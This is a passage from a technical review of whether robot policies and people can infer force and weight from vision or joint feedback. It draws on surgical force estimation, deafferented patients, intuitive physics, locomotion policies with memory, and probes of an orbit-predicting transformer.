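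The evidence on how viewpoint affects accuracy is less clear. Chua and colleagues describe the image-only network as sensitive to viewpoint because its errors varied in the direction in which a single camera conveys depth worst. But moving the camera and robot sideways to new positions made little difference to the error averaged over all directions, which was 0.46 to 0.52 newtons, against 0.50 newtons in comparable training positions. The new positions were at most 4 centimetres from the centre, and the camera kept pointing at the tissue, so these results are weak evidence about the larger movements of an endoscope.

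Depth caused more problems when the estimates were used as live feedback. In a follow-up, *Characterization of Real-time Haptic Feedback from Multimodal Neural Network-based Force Estimates*, Chua and Okamura used the networks' outputs to push back against a simulated operator's hand. In the direction with the least depth information, the silicone's stiffness was 314 N/m with the force sensor but 88 N/m with the image-only network, so an operator would have felt little more than a quarter of the real stiffness. Even so, the image-only network gave the most consistently stable feedback, while the two networks that used the robot's state caused strong oscillations in one direction.

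Reconstructing the scene in 3D can solve much of the viewpoint problem. In *Object-Centered Reconstruction for Vision-Based 3D Force Estimation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed pieces of pig colon from stereo endoscope images and described the tissue's movement relative to the colon rather than the camera. They trained their model with the colon in one orientation, then tested it after turning the colon by about 90 and 180 degrees and changing the camera's view. The model's average error was 1.30 newtons, compared with 2.74 newtons for a network that received plain images.

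This does not solve the stiffness problem, because both samples came from one section of colon, and Zhang and colleagues warn that differences in stiffness, thickness or tension would change the relation between deformation and force. They also applied the network to video of surgery on a human patient, where the predicted force rose as the surgeon pulled. They had no measurements to compare this prediction with, so they present its size only as a relative value.

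Other surgical systems also recover how a force changes more easily than how large it is. *SurgeMOD* (2024), which estimates forces from tissue motion in the image, lists the lack of absolute physical units among its limitations. *Vision-Based Force Estimation for Minimally Invasive Telesurgery* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2024) combines contact detection with local stiffness models. According to Zhang and colleagues, its vision-only results depended on rescaling the predictions to match forces measured in the test itself, and a surgeon would not have those measurements.

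### Doors and drawers

When someone opens a drawer, often nothing in view bends noticeably, but two recent systems can still estimate the force. Both learned from Hoi!, a collection of videos of people and a sensor-equipped gripper operating doors, drawers and similar objects. *EgoPhys* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) predicted the peak force from a head-mounted camera with a mean absolute error of 5.2 newtons, or about 30% of the true value on average. *VidForce* (Mohiuddin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed camera and had an error of 4.8 newtons on a different selection of recordings.

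Much of this accuracy seems to come from recognising the object. When Dong and colleagues used only features that describe the scene and its objects, the error was 5.8 newtons, compared with 7.0 newtons when they used only features that describe motion. They also split their 336 clips at random between training and test. The clips came from only 18 scenes, so a drawer in the test set may well have appeared in training. They leave unseen scenes and objects to future work.

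VidForce is designed to estimate force by recognizing the kind of interaction shown. It mixes ten learned force patterns according to visual and language features, such as which part moves and whether it opens or closes, and then adjusts the result to the video. For videos of people, the training label is the force that the gripper needed in a paired recording of the same interaction. If one person eased a drawer open and another yanked it, both videos could have the same label. This suits Mohiuddin and colleagues' goal of predicting how hard a robot should pull, but the output is a typical force for that object and action rather than a measurement of the force the person used.

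### Policies without force labels

If an estimator is accurate on new objects without access to correlates, the images contain information about the force and a network can extract it. A policy with the same camera could in principle learn to do the same. A poor result proves less, because a better method may succeed with the same video, as the colon experiment showed.

Imitation learning teaches a policy to use the bend of a finger only if the bend predicts the demonstrator's next action better than correlates such as the gripper's opening. The comparison policy in VISTA relied on the gripper's opening even though it had a camera close to the fingers. After demonstrations with objects of five widths, it still struggled with the narrow ones and squeezed the wide ones too hard. Doubling the demonstrations from 20 to 40 helped only slightly. These datasets are small, however, and the policy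 received the scene as a 3D point cloud, in which slight bending may be hard to detect.

Training a policy on force labels doesn't guarantee that it will handle objects carefully either. Chen and colleagues' Fin Ray policy learned to predict a force with every action, but it never picked a berry successfully without the separate rule for choosing among its proposals.

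## What do people show when they must judge force by eye?

Force-estimating networks learn from measured forces, which most vision-only policies never receive. Some people also have to judge force by eye, including surgeons who operate robots that transmit no force to their hands and a few patients who have lost their sense of touch through illness. Their performance shows how much a learner can tell about force from ordinary sight, although all of them had felt forces for years beforehand.

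### Two meanings of "sensory substitution"

Researchers call such cases sensory substitution, a term with two meanings. It can refer to a device that measures something a person cannot sense and presents it through another sense. In the 1960s, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita built a chair that turned a television camera's picture into a pattern of 400 vibrating points on the sitter's back. With practice, blind people learned to recognise objects from the vibrations. Force displays work the same way. Miller, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of haptic feedback on applied intracorporeal forces*, mention a surgical grasper whose readings appeared as a coloured pressure map, with a bar for the total force. The arrows in the paper-cup experiment also displayed force visually.

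The term can also refer to unaided compensation, in which a person infers the missing quantity from what they already see. *The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* (Bergholz, Ferle and Weber, 2023) uses the term for devices, while *Role of haptic feedback technologies and novel engineering developments for surgical training* (Laga Boul-Atarass, Rubio Manzanares Dorado and colleagues, 2025) uses it for surgeons who have learned to rely on visual cues instead of touch. Only unaided compensation resembles the task of a vision-only policy, because a force display needs a force sensor and the viewer only has to read the length of a bar.

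### Surgeons

Surgeons who operate with robots usually watch the tissue through a stereo camera. Trute, Alijani and Erden (2024), in *Visual cues of soft-tissue behaviour in minimal-invasive and robotic surgery*, collected the visual cues they may be able to use to judge force. Bowel turns paler when an instrument grips it and interrupts its blood supply. When a surgeon pulls on wet tissue, the round highlights on it become a sharp white line along the stretched edge. A grip is probably harder to judge than a pull, because it doesn't move the tissue in any particular direction and the instrument covers the point of contact. Trute and colleagues found little research on how surgeons use such cues to control force, since most of the work is about recognising tissue.

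Experience seems to help. Wong and Crowe (2023), in *Visualisation ergonomics and robotic surgery*, describe an experiment by Meccariello and colleagues in which 25 surgeons examined custom-made membranes without touch feedback. The surgeons had to judge how thick the membranes were and which quadrant contained a hidden metal clip. The experts found the clip in 67% of cases and the non-experts in 37%. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time if the clip was equally often in each quadrant, so the non-experts did only a little better than chance. Both percentages are imprecise because there were so few surgeons. Finding a clip is also easier than estimating a force, because it only requires noticing that one part of the membrane gives way less than the rest.

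According to Case Western Reserve University's *Visual Force Sensing and Haptic Feedback*, experienced surgeons often report that they can "feel" in their hands the forces they see acting on the tissue. Wong and Crowe call this a pseudo-tactile sensation. Such reports suggest that the image leads surgeons to expect a certain force, but they don't show that the expectation is accurate. A surgeon used to healthy tissue might feel the usual resistance while pulling on tissue that is unusually stiff.

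Adding touch or force feedback to surgical robots improves performance, which suggests that sight does not fully replace touch. Bergholz and colleagues combined 56 studies, with 768 participants in all, that compared surgical robots with and without such feedback, excluding displays that show force as an image or sound. They expressed each benefit as Hedges' g, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.8 is large and anything below 0.2 is negligible. Feedback improved every measure, with a g of 0.83 for the force applied, 0.83 for time, 1.50 for accuracy and 0.80 for success rates. A positive g for applied force means gentler handling, and this benefit depended strongly on experience.

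| Participants | Groups studied | g for applied force | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surgical training | 23 | 0.98 | 0.65 to 1.31 |
| Medical training, at most a year's practice in the procedure | 13 | 0.68 | 0.44 to 0.93 |
| Several years' practice in the procedure | 10 | 0.15 | −0.18 to 0.47 |

The result for experts could mean that they have learned to judge force by eye, or that they handle tissue gently out of habit, which leaves feedback little to correct. The confidence interval is also consistent with a moderate benefit from feedback. Feedback greatly improved the experts' accuracy (g = 2.78), although that figure comes from only two groups of experts.

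Novices need more than sight to press gently. Miller and colleagues asked 30 people without surgical experience to trace circles on paper with a pencil fixed to a surgical robot, pressing as gently as they could. The median peak force was 6.43 newtons with sight alone and 3.57 newtons with force feedback. The image contained evidence of contact, because the pencil cast a shadow and the paper moved slightly under pressure. But the participants watched an ordinary flat screen, and a stereo view might have reduced the difference.

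### Does it help to have felt the material?

Surgeons who learned on open operations have felt tissue in their own hands. Chua, Jarc and colleagues (2020), in *Task Dynamics of Prior Training Influence Visual Force Estimation Ability During Teleoperation*, tested whether this kind of experience improves force estimates by eye. They recruited 33 novices and analysed the results of 30. Each participant learned to stretch a red silicone strip with a requested force in one of three ways:

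- by hand, with surgical forceps;
- by teleoperating a surgical robot with force feedback;
- by teleoperating the same robot without force feedback.

Everyone practised five forces between 1.5 and 5.5 newtons, 30 times each. After every attempt, the screen showed the error in newtons and whether the pull had been too strong or too weak. In the test, all three groups teleoperated the robot without force feedback and were no longer shown their errors. They pulled the strip with eight forces from 0.75 to 7.5 newtons, five times each. Then, in a new task, they pressed a probe into a disc of the same silicone with forces of 1, 3, 5 and 7 newtons.

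People, like policies, will use a correlate of what they are meant to judge if the training conditions allow it. In a pilot study, participants judged how far they had pulled by comparing the tip of the instrument with the edge of the picture. This worked only because the camera stayed still, so Chua and colleagues shifted the picture sideways by a random amount on every pull.

All three groups pulled too hard when asked for small forces and too softly when asked for large ones. Within the range they had practised, they did about equally well, apart from some differences between the hand-trained and force-feedback groups at 4 and 5 newtons. At 6.5 and 7.5 newtons, above that range, the hand-trained group fell short by significantly more than the other two groups. Chua and colleagues suspect this was because the hand had to move twice as far as the instrument in teleoperation, and the hand-trained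 group had never practised such long pulls.

For the pressing task, Chua and colleagues multiplied each error by the time taken, so that slow, careful attempts gained no advantage. The force-feedback group did worse than both other groups at 1 newton and worse than the hand-trained group at 3 newtons. At higher forces, the groups did not differ significantly. Chua and colleagues take this as some evidence that the hand-trained group had learned the silicone's stiffness and could use that knowledge in a new movement. But the group that had never felt the silicone's resistance also beat the force-feedback group at 1 newton, so felt force alone cannot explain the advantage.

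The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that people must have felt a material to judge forces on it by eye. But it can't show that touch is unnecessary, because even the group without force feedback had stretched and pressed soft things all their lives. All participants could also feel the position of their own arm, and they were told the correct force after each of 150 practice pulls, which is similar to training a network with force labels.

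Software faded the silicone on the screen from deep red to light pink in proportion to the force sensor's reading, to imitate the way tissue pales under tension. The colour therefore added a form of sensory substitution, like Bach-y-Rita's chair, to a test of unaided sight. A participant could have learned which shade of pink corresponded to 4 newtons without attending to how far the silicone stretched. Chua and colleagues suggest that the group without force feedback did well at pressing because it had learned to read the colour.

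### People who have lost touch

Two patients known as GL and IW are more like a policy without touch. Both can move but have lost touch and proprioception in most of the body, so they must watch their limbs to control them. Researchers call such people deafferented, because the nerves that carry these sensations to the brain no longer work.

Fleury, Bard and colleagues gave GL an appearance-matched test of weight. As Université Laval's *Proprioception* (1996) describes it, she lifted ten identical-looking containers of 95 to 195 grams and judged whether each was lighter or heavier than a 145-gram reference. When she could see her hand, she could detect differences of about 10 grams, almost as well as healthy participants. When she couldn't see her movements, she needed a difference of 46 grams, while the healthy participants did as well as before.

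IW shows the same pattern. Cole and Sedgwick (1992) found in *The perceptions of force and of movement* that he could detect a difference of 20 grams in 200 when he could move his forearm and watch it. With his eyes shut, he could do no better than tell 200 grams from 400.

The containers looked alike, so the patients could not have judged them by colour or size. Film of GL's lifts showed that heavier containers rose more slowly, and the researchers concluded that she inferred the weight from the peak speed. IW seems to lift every object with the same push and watch how fast and how far it rises, since a heavier object will rise more slowly. In *Production and perception of grip force without proprioception*, GL could match the force of one hand with the other, so the patients may also have some sense of how hard they are trying. But the patients' results without sight show that any such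 sense is too crude to detect small differences in weight.

IW's method also seems to protect him from a common error. In the size-weight illusion, people lift two objects of equal weight and the smaller one feels heavier. The usual explanation is that they expect the larger one to weigh more and are surprised by how easily it rises. Expectation alone can produce the effect. In *Lifting without Seeing*, Buckingham and Goodale (2010) showed people a small or a large object, then blocked their sight and had them lift the same medium-sized cube every time. The cube felt heavier after they had seen the small object.

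In a 2000 experiment, Flanagan and Beltzner had people alternately lift a large and a small cube of equal weight many times. At first, people used more force on the large cube. After several lifts, their fingertip forces matched the true weight, but they still judged the small cube to be heavier. People can grip an object with the right force while misjudging its weight, so a separate readout, such as a spoken answer or a probe on a policy's activations, may not show what controls an action.

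Buckingham, Michelakakis and Cole (2016), in *Perceiving and acting upon weight illusions in the absence of somatosensory information*, tested IW with six cylinders in three sizes, half of them weighing 400 grams and half 550. He showed almost no size-weight illusion, although they had expected an unusually strong one because he relies so heavily on sight. On a standardised scale, the difference he reported between small and large cylinders of equal weight was 0.06, compared with 0.82 for seven people of similar age. He noticed the real difference of 150 grams about as well as the others did (0.90 against 1.11).

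IW expected the larger cylinders to be heavier when he looked at them before lifting. After lifting them, he apparently judged their weight by how they moved and not by their size, which would have misled him. He was less clearly immune to a related illusion. His ratings of three 700-gram cubes that looked like polystyrene, wood and stone did not differ significantly from those of the comparison group.

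### Does movement specify force?

GL and IW can also judge weight by watching other people. In *Inferring another's expectation from action* (Bosbach, Cole and Prinz, 2005), they watched films of people lifting boxes. According to the Max Planck Society's account, *What we Cannot Do Ourselves, we Cannot Understand in Others* (2005), they judged the weights as well as healthy viewers did. But the experimenters had misled some of the lifters, for example by telling them that a 3-kilogram box weighed 18 kilograms. Healthy viewers could tell from the mismatch between preparation and lift that these lifters had expected a different weight, while GL and IW had great difficulty doing so. Bosbach and colleagues suggest that recognizing a mistaken expectation requires simulating the movement with one's own motor system, which depends on bodily sensation. With only two patients, that explanation remains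 tentative, but judging weight from a movement evidently does not require the sensation they lack.

An older dispute in psychology is about why people's movements reveal the weight of what they lift. For *Visual perception of lifted weight*, Runeson and Frykholm (1981) filmed a person lifting and carrying a box so that only 21 bright patches on the body and box were visible. The 26 observers could still judge the box's weight. Runeson and Frykholm concluded that because bodies obey mechanics, their movement specifies the forces behind it, and that people can perceive those forces directly, without working them out.

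A person who holds a box in front of them, for example, must lean back to avoid toppling. If a box of mass m is a distance d in front of the feet, a body of mass M has to shift its centre of mass backwards by x = md/M. A 60-kilogram person holding a 10-kilogram box 40 centimetres in front of their feet must shift by 6.7 centimetres. This lean is hard to fake, because a person who leans back that far without a load will fall over. Speed is easier to fake. Bingham notes that a lifter can make a box look heavier by raising it slowly. But when Runeson and Frykholm asked lifters to pretend that a box had a different weight, observers still perceived the real one, according to *Perception of box lifting in a point light display paradigm*.

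By the same equation, a 90-kilogram person with a 15-kilogram box also shifts by 6.7 centimetres, so the lean gives only the ratio of the box's mass to the lifter's. Observers' errors are consistent with this limit. In *The limits of visual mass perception* (2009), Shim, Hecht and colleagues cite an experiment with four lifters of different sizes in which observers underestimated a 20-kilogram box by more than 5 kilograms. Observers tend to overestimate light boxes. Shim and colleagues argue that accurate judgement may occur only in specific circumstances.

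Critics of the lifted-box experiments pointed out that observers had seen a reference lift of known weight and might have used it to convert the movements into kilograms. In later experiments, feeling a known weight reduced the random scatter in people's judgements as much as seeing a reference lift did. This suggests that people, like the algorithms that recover mass from video, need a reference measurement to get an absolute value.

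People may not even need to see movement to judge weight. *Visual Perception of Lifted Weight From Kinematic and Static (Photographic) Displays* (Valenti and Costall, 1997) found that people could distinguish weights impressively well from still photographs of certain phases of lifting and carrying. They may still use physical cues, since a photograph can show how the lifter leans.

Collisions allow a more precise test because a formula gives the correct answer. Suppose ball A rolls at speed u into a stationary ball B, and their velocities afterwards are v_A and v_B. Conservation of momentum gives the ratio of their masses, m_A/m_B = v_B/(u − v_A). If A arrives at 1 metre per second and continues at 0.17 while B moves off at 0.67, then A's mass is 0.67/0.83, or about 0.8, times B's.

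In 1989, Gilden and Proffitt argued that people do not perceive this ratio but rely on two rules of thumb: the ball that bounces back is lighter, and the ball that moves off faster is lighter. These rules often work, but in the example A does not bounce back and B is faster, so people using them would wrongly judge B to be lighter. People do tend to overestimate the mass of the ball that was moving first. They would not make such a consistent error if they perceived the dynamics directly.

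Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*, explained the same errors without rules of thumb. They assume that people apply correct mechanics to speeds they see imprecisely. In the example, someone who sees B's speed as 0.85 instead of 0.67 will calculate a ratio of 1.02 and judge A to be slightly heavier. The model weights each combination of possible masses, speeds and degrees of bounciness by how common it is and how well it fits the imprecise observation. This Bayesian inference produces consistent errors because prior expectations shift uncertain estimates in particular directions. With one set of parameters, the model could also predict when people judge that one object caused another to move, whereas rules of thumb would have to be invented separately for each kind of judgement.

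The three views make different predictions when the display changes:

- If people perceive the dynamics directly, they should be accurate whenever the movement is clearly visible, at least after practice.
- If they use rules, they should keep making the same errors wherever the rules fail, however clearly they see the movement.
- If they apply mechanics to blurred measurements, their errors should shrink as the display becomes clearer, and they should still do better than guessing when part of it is missing.

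A later experiment hid one of the balls after the collision. The leading version of the rules compares both balls, so it predicts that people could only guess. People did better than guessing, as the Bayesian account predicts. Simple rules also could not account for people's answers in *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics*, where they had to predict where an object would go after it passed out of sight and bounced.

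This evidence counts against only two specific rules, and people may still use other shortcuts. For example, the rule "a ball that bounces back is light" still works when the other ball is hidden. Enough such rules together could match correct mechanics in every collision that experimenters have tried. Accurate judgements alone therefore can't show that a person calculates with mass and momentum, just as a policy's success alone can't show that it represents force.

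### How far does the comparison with a policy hold?

GL and IW show that people can use sight instead of touch to judge at least one hidden quantity, weight, and can detect differences of less than 10% in favourable conditions. But they saw the whole lift rather than a single image, knew roughly how hard they had pushed, and could choose a push that made the effect of the weight visible. A policy trained by imitation may lack both the memory and the demonstrations needed to do the same.

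The larger difference is what people had learned beforehand. IW lost his sense of touch at 19 and was 62 when Buckingham and colleagues tested him. Most people spend years feeling how much resistance goes with a given dent, bend or sag, which gives them something like the force labels a network needs for regression. Experience of movement may matter even when people only watch others. Albergoni, Biggio and colleagues (2023) report in *Sensorimotor expertise influences perceptual weight judgments during observation of a sport-specific gesture* that experience with lifting influences how people judge the weight in videos of deadlifts. Operators who succeed at teleoperation also draw on this history.

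A policy might not need that history for every task. It could learn that heavy objects rise slowly under the same push just by watching many lifts and finding out which objects were heavy, for instance because they slipped from a light grip. The patients' results are compatible with this, since the patients had to relearn movement by sight after their illness. But the results can't confirm it, because the patients may have used their memories to help interpret what they saw. People born without touch would be a closer match to such a policy.

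In *Observation of Both Skilled and Erroneous Object Lifting*, people watched someone lift two objects that looked identical but differed in weight, and afterwards they adjusted their own lifting forces better. The viewers already knew from their own lifting how much force a heavy object needs, so they didn't have to learn this from video alone. A policy would have to learn how force relates to weight, either from the demonstrated actions or from its own failures.

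If the images contain enough information to infer the force, a policy could in principle judge it better than any surgeon. Novices in Miller and colleagues' study pressed nearly twice as hard without force feedback, but software can measure the movement of a sheet of paper more finely than a person watching a screen can, so human errors don't set a limit for policies.

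## Can a robot infer hidden quantities from the record of its own movements?

A policy without cameras or touch sensors can learn about forces by comparing the movements it commanded with the movements that followed. Such policies, mostly for walking robots, gave the clearest early evidence that a network can infer a quantity it has no sensor for.

The signal comes from the controllers that move the joints. A common type applies the torque τ = K_p(q* − q) − K_d·v, where q* is the commanded angle, q the actual angle, v the joint's speed, and K_p and K_d are fixed gains. When the joint is still, the torque is K_p times the angle error. Suppose K_p is 55 newton-metres per radian and the joint holds a full drink can at the end of a 30-centimetre link. The can adds a torque of 1.0 newton-metre, so the joint settles about 1.1 degrees lower than without it. An empty can lowers the joint by only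 0.05 degrees. A weak motor could cause the same sag, but the errors from a series of different movements can narrow down the cause.

### Why varied simulations reward memory

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn a block in a five-fingered robot hand. They used a method called domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, they multiplied the masses by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, the friction by 0.7 to 1.3 and the block's dimensions by 0.95 to 1.05, and they kept these values until the episode ended.

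Reinforcement learning trained the policy by letting it try actions and strengthening those that earned a reward. Turning the block towards its target earned points, and dropping it lost 20. A policy with memory can adjust its actions to what happened in the first few seconds, whereas one without memory must settle on a single compromise for heavy and light blocks, as in the example of the cups. The reward depends on acting in a way that suits the block's mass, though not on estimating that mass.

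In simulation, networks with and without memory did equally well unless the physics was randomised, in which case the network with memory did better. On the real hand, it achieved a median of 13 successful rotations in a row, compared with 3.5 and 3 for two policies without memory. Each median comes from only ten trials, run at different times on a hand that often needed repair.

After five seconds of simulated handling, the policy's memory also revealed whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. However, the policy received more than a record of the hand's movements. Its inputs were the positions of the five fingertips from motion capture, the block's position, and the rotation still needed. The block's position and rotation came from motion capture or three cameras. The policy received no touch readings or joint angles. Because the fingertips press on the block's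 surface, their distance from its centre largely reveals its size, so this result doesn't show that the policy inferred a force.

Mass is a better test. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) gave a policy similar inputs, plus the angles of the cube's faces. They then trained probes with one hidden layer to classify each quantity as above or below average from the policy's memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did little better than guessing. Within seconds they classified the cube's size correctly in over 80% of cases, but its mass in only 50% to 60%. The memory of a policy that turned a plain block contained more information about mass. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that mass was more useful to this policy because it tossed the block, whereas the other turned the Rubik's cube slowly. But slow handling also reveals less about mass,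 so the cube's mass may have been hard to infer rather than unimportant.

As the randomisation ranges grew, the accuracy of decoding block size rose from 68% to 83%. The policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, so randomisation alone may not explain the whole increase.

### Teachers that receive the answers

Learning from a history of sensor readings by reward alone can be too slow. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, found that a policy for a blind four-legged robot failed to learn to walk this way within a reasonable time. They split the training into stages:

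1. A teacher policy learns to walk in simulation by reinforcement learning. Its inputs include true values that a real robot couldn't measure: the shape of the ground around each foot, contacts and contact forces, friction, and any outside force on the body. Part of the teacher's network compresses these values into a summary.
2. A student policy receives only readings that the real robot has, from its joints and an inertial sensor, over the past two seconds. It learns to reproduce both the teacher's action and the teacher's summary.
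3. The student controls the simulated robot during its own training, and the teacher provides the right answer for each situation that results. The student therefore also learns how to recover from its own mistakes.
4. The real robot runs the student alone.

The student minimises (ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)², where a is the action, l is the summary and a bar marks the teacher's version. To reproduce the summary, the student must extract whatever information the sensor history contains about the ground and the forces.

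Lee and colleagues then froze the student and trained a second network to reconstruct the hidden values from its activations. When the real robot walked onto a wet whiteboard, the friction estimate fell as soon as the first foot slipped. It rose again about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground, which matches the length of the policy's memory. When the robot carried a 10-kilogram load, the reconstruction showed a downward force.

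These reconstructions are weaker evidence than they look. The student had learned to copy a summary computed from the same quantities, so some of them were almost certain to be decodable. The second network also received the current sensor readings, and Lee and colleagues give examples of its output rather than error rates. But the policy did benefit from its history. When a simulated 50-newton force pushed the robot sideways for five seconds, the robot strayed 35.5% less from its course with a policy that had two seconds of memory than with one that had a single time step.

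A summary of the physical parameters can be useful without listing each one separately. In *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), the teacher's network compressed 17 values, including load, friction and the strength of each motor, into 8 numbers.

A second network learned to estimate those 8 numbers from half a second of the robot's movements and commands. The robot's inputs included readings from on/off contact sensors in its feet, so it had some touch information.

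Kumar and colleagues point out that the 8 numbers don't have to be physically correct, as long as they lead to the right action. This avoids some of the problems with ratios described earlier. A motor that delivers 90% of its expected torque sags as far under a total load of 4.5 kilograms as a normal motor does under 5 kilograms. The joint error is the same in both cases, but so is the correction needed. In simulated tests, the policy succeeded in 73.5% of trials, close to the 76.2% for a policy given the true summary. A version that explicitly estimated the 17 values succeeded in only 56.5%, fewer than the 62.4% for a policy trained to cope with all conditions without estimating any of them.

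If a probe fails to find friction or mass as a separate quantity, that doesn't show that the policy ignores it. Some later systems estimate physical quantities explicitly. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes one that learns to output the total external force along three axes, but doesn't try to reconstruct every property of the load.

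A teacher can also have too much information. In *Contact-Consistent Learning of Persistent Route Memory for Blind Legged Navigation*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to navigate mazes using its joint readings, motor torques and inertial sensor. After hitting a dead end, the robot had to return to the junction and take the other branch. When the teacher's map showed only walls that the robot had touched, the student chose the open branch every time. When the map showed every wall, the teacher succeeded on every layout, but its student chose correctly only 81% of the time. The student could not learn to reproduce decisions based on walls it had never touched, which is another example of the imitation gap.

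### Does the policy use what it remembers?

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents without a teacher's summary to copy, so the designers did not choose what the agents remembered. The agents received only their position, their heading and the location of a goal, and earned rewards for approaching it. They reached the goal in 95.1% of trials in unfamiliar houses. They had no collision sensor, but a linear probe on their memory detected collisions with 98% accuracy, presumably because a blocked step moves the agent less than a free one. The researchers also decoded maps of open space from the memory. When they transplanted one agent's memory into a second agent, the second navigated the same route much better and took shortcuts, so the remembered information affected its behaviour.

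Feng and colleagues tested more precisely whether a robot uses its memory of contact. They placed the simulated robot at a junction in the same position and posture after two different histories, one with the left branch blocked and one with the right. Its current readings were the same in both cases. The robot chose the open branch in all 100 pairs. When the researchers erased the 32 numbers that carried its memory of contact, it chose correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance. When they swapped in the memory from the other history, it walked into the blocked branch every time.

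This shows that the policy used the encoded information, although that information was the location of a wall rather than the size of a force. The memory faded as the delay between the collision and the choice grew, with accuracy falling to 70% at 20 seconds and to chance at 30. On a real robot, the full system succeeded in 87% of 30 trials, and the failures came mainly from errors in estimating the robot's position.

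A policy's memory can also be wrong. In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a blind humanoid in simulation to walk on stairs and slopes, and also to reconstruct the ground beneath it. They then probed the layer just before the action output for the height of the ground. The probes had an R² of 0.54 for the true height and 0.92 for the policy's own reconstruction, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than the average. The layer therefore reflected the policy's estimate much more closely than the actual terrain.

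In one encounter with a staircase, the reconstructed slope was 0.175 radians when a foot first struck a step, while the true slope was about 0.3. The estimate rose above 0.5 within half a second and approached the true value only after the robot had stepped up. The reconstruction also smoothed the edges of the steps, much as a network averages the masses of cups that look alike.

### Outside the training range

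According to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), developers usually expect a policy to work on a real robot if the randomised ranges include that robot's true properties. But the ranges are not guaranteed to include them. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) warns that widening the ranges too far can make a policy overcautious.

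Some policies have worked outside the range of conditions they were trained on. Kumar and colleagues trained with loads of up to 6 kilograms, but their real robot carried 12 kilograms, its own weight, with a high success rate over five trials. Lee and colleagues never simulated the 10-kilogram load that their robot carried over steps, but their training did include outside forces on the body, and a load acts much like a steady downward push. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the robot hand, which changed its friction and shape. The hand still turned the cube, but they didn't count successes. These results don't establish how far outside its training range a policy remains reliable.

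More varied training can also make a hidden quantity harder to infer. Feng and colleagues left random pushes out of training because the robot's sensors can't distinguish a push from contact with a wall. If someone leans on the robot, it could therefore wrongly remember a path as blocked.

### Why this does not carry over to cameras

Joint errors, the gaps between commanded and measured positions, contain information about force because the controller converts these gaps into force. Two fingers can hold the rigid block from the earlier example with 5 or 50 newtons, and the images are the same. But if the gripper's controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 5,000 N/m, the commanded position of each finger lies 1 millimetre inside the block's surface for the light grip and 10 millimetres inside for the firm one. A camera-based policy can use this gap only if it also receives joint readings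 and its own commands.

Even then, the readings can be imprecise or faint. *Blind Dexterity* (2026), which trains humanoids to handle objects such as suitcases without cameras or touch, describes the signal from contact as "a noisy, spatially coarse proxy" for the load on the joints. Contact is easier to detect in walking robots because their legs carry their whole weight, and a slip or an added load disturbs the entire body, while a can of drink has much less effect on a heavy arm.

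In these simulations, mass and friction also vary independently of appearance, and the policy learns from the consequences of its own actions, whereas most camera-based policies copy demonstrations. Those demonstrations can contain cues that correlate with weight, such as the red label. A camera-based policy could learn from randomised simulations or from a teacher with touch sensing, but it could still infer only what its images and other inputs reveal.

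A policy trained without a camera can still rely on correlations specific to its training environment. When Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths. It succeeded in every trial in that house but failed every trial in new ones.

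## Do models trained to predict motion recover the forces behind it?

Developers increasingly build robot policies on networks that first learned to predict how a scene will change. This training needs no force labels, because the predictions can be compared with later frames of the same video. Developers hope that a network can predict motion well only if it represents what causes the motion, including mass and force.

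Models trained to predict motion may not recover the forces behind it, because motion can be predicted without them. Johannes Kepler accurately predicted the positions of the planets by describing their orbits as ellipses, without a law for the force that kept them in orbit. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity, F = G·m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law can also be used to calculate things that the ellipses can't, such as the weight of a stone.

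### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained on orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

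They then fine-tuned the network, or trained it further, to output the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the recorded positions, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they analysed the predicted forces with symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and three did not include distance.

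Symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, so the five formulas may show only that the predictions follow no simple law. But it found Newton's law in all five samples when Vafa and colleagues applied it to predictions from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Missing information could explain part of the failure. A heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same orbit around a much heavier sun, so a model can't infer the planet's mass or the size of the force on it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. In the larger test, the training data included two true force values from every test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses,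 where both masses affect the motion, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that a network might have learned. Vafa and colleagues therefore developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. The test has five steps:

1. The researchers choose a state, the set of quantities that should determine what happens next. For orbits, these are the relative positions, the relative velocities and the masses.
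2. They create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the labels are a different made-up function of the state.
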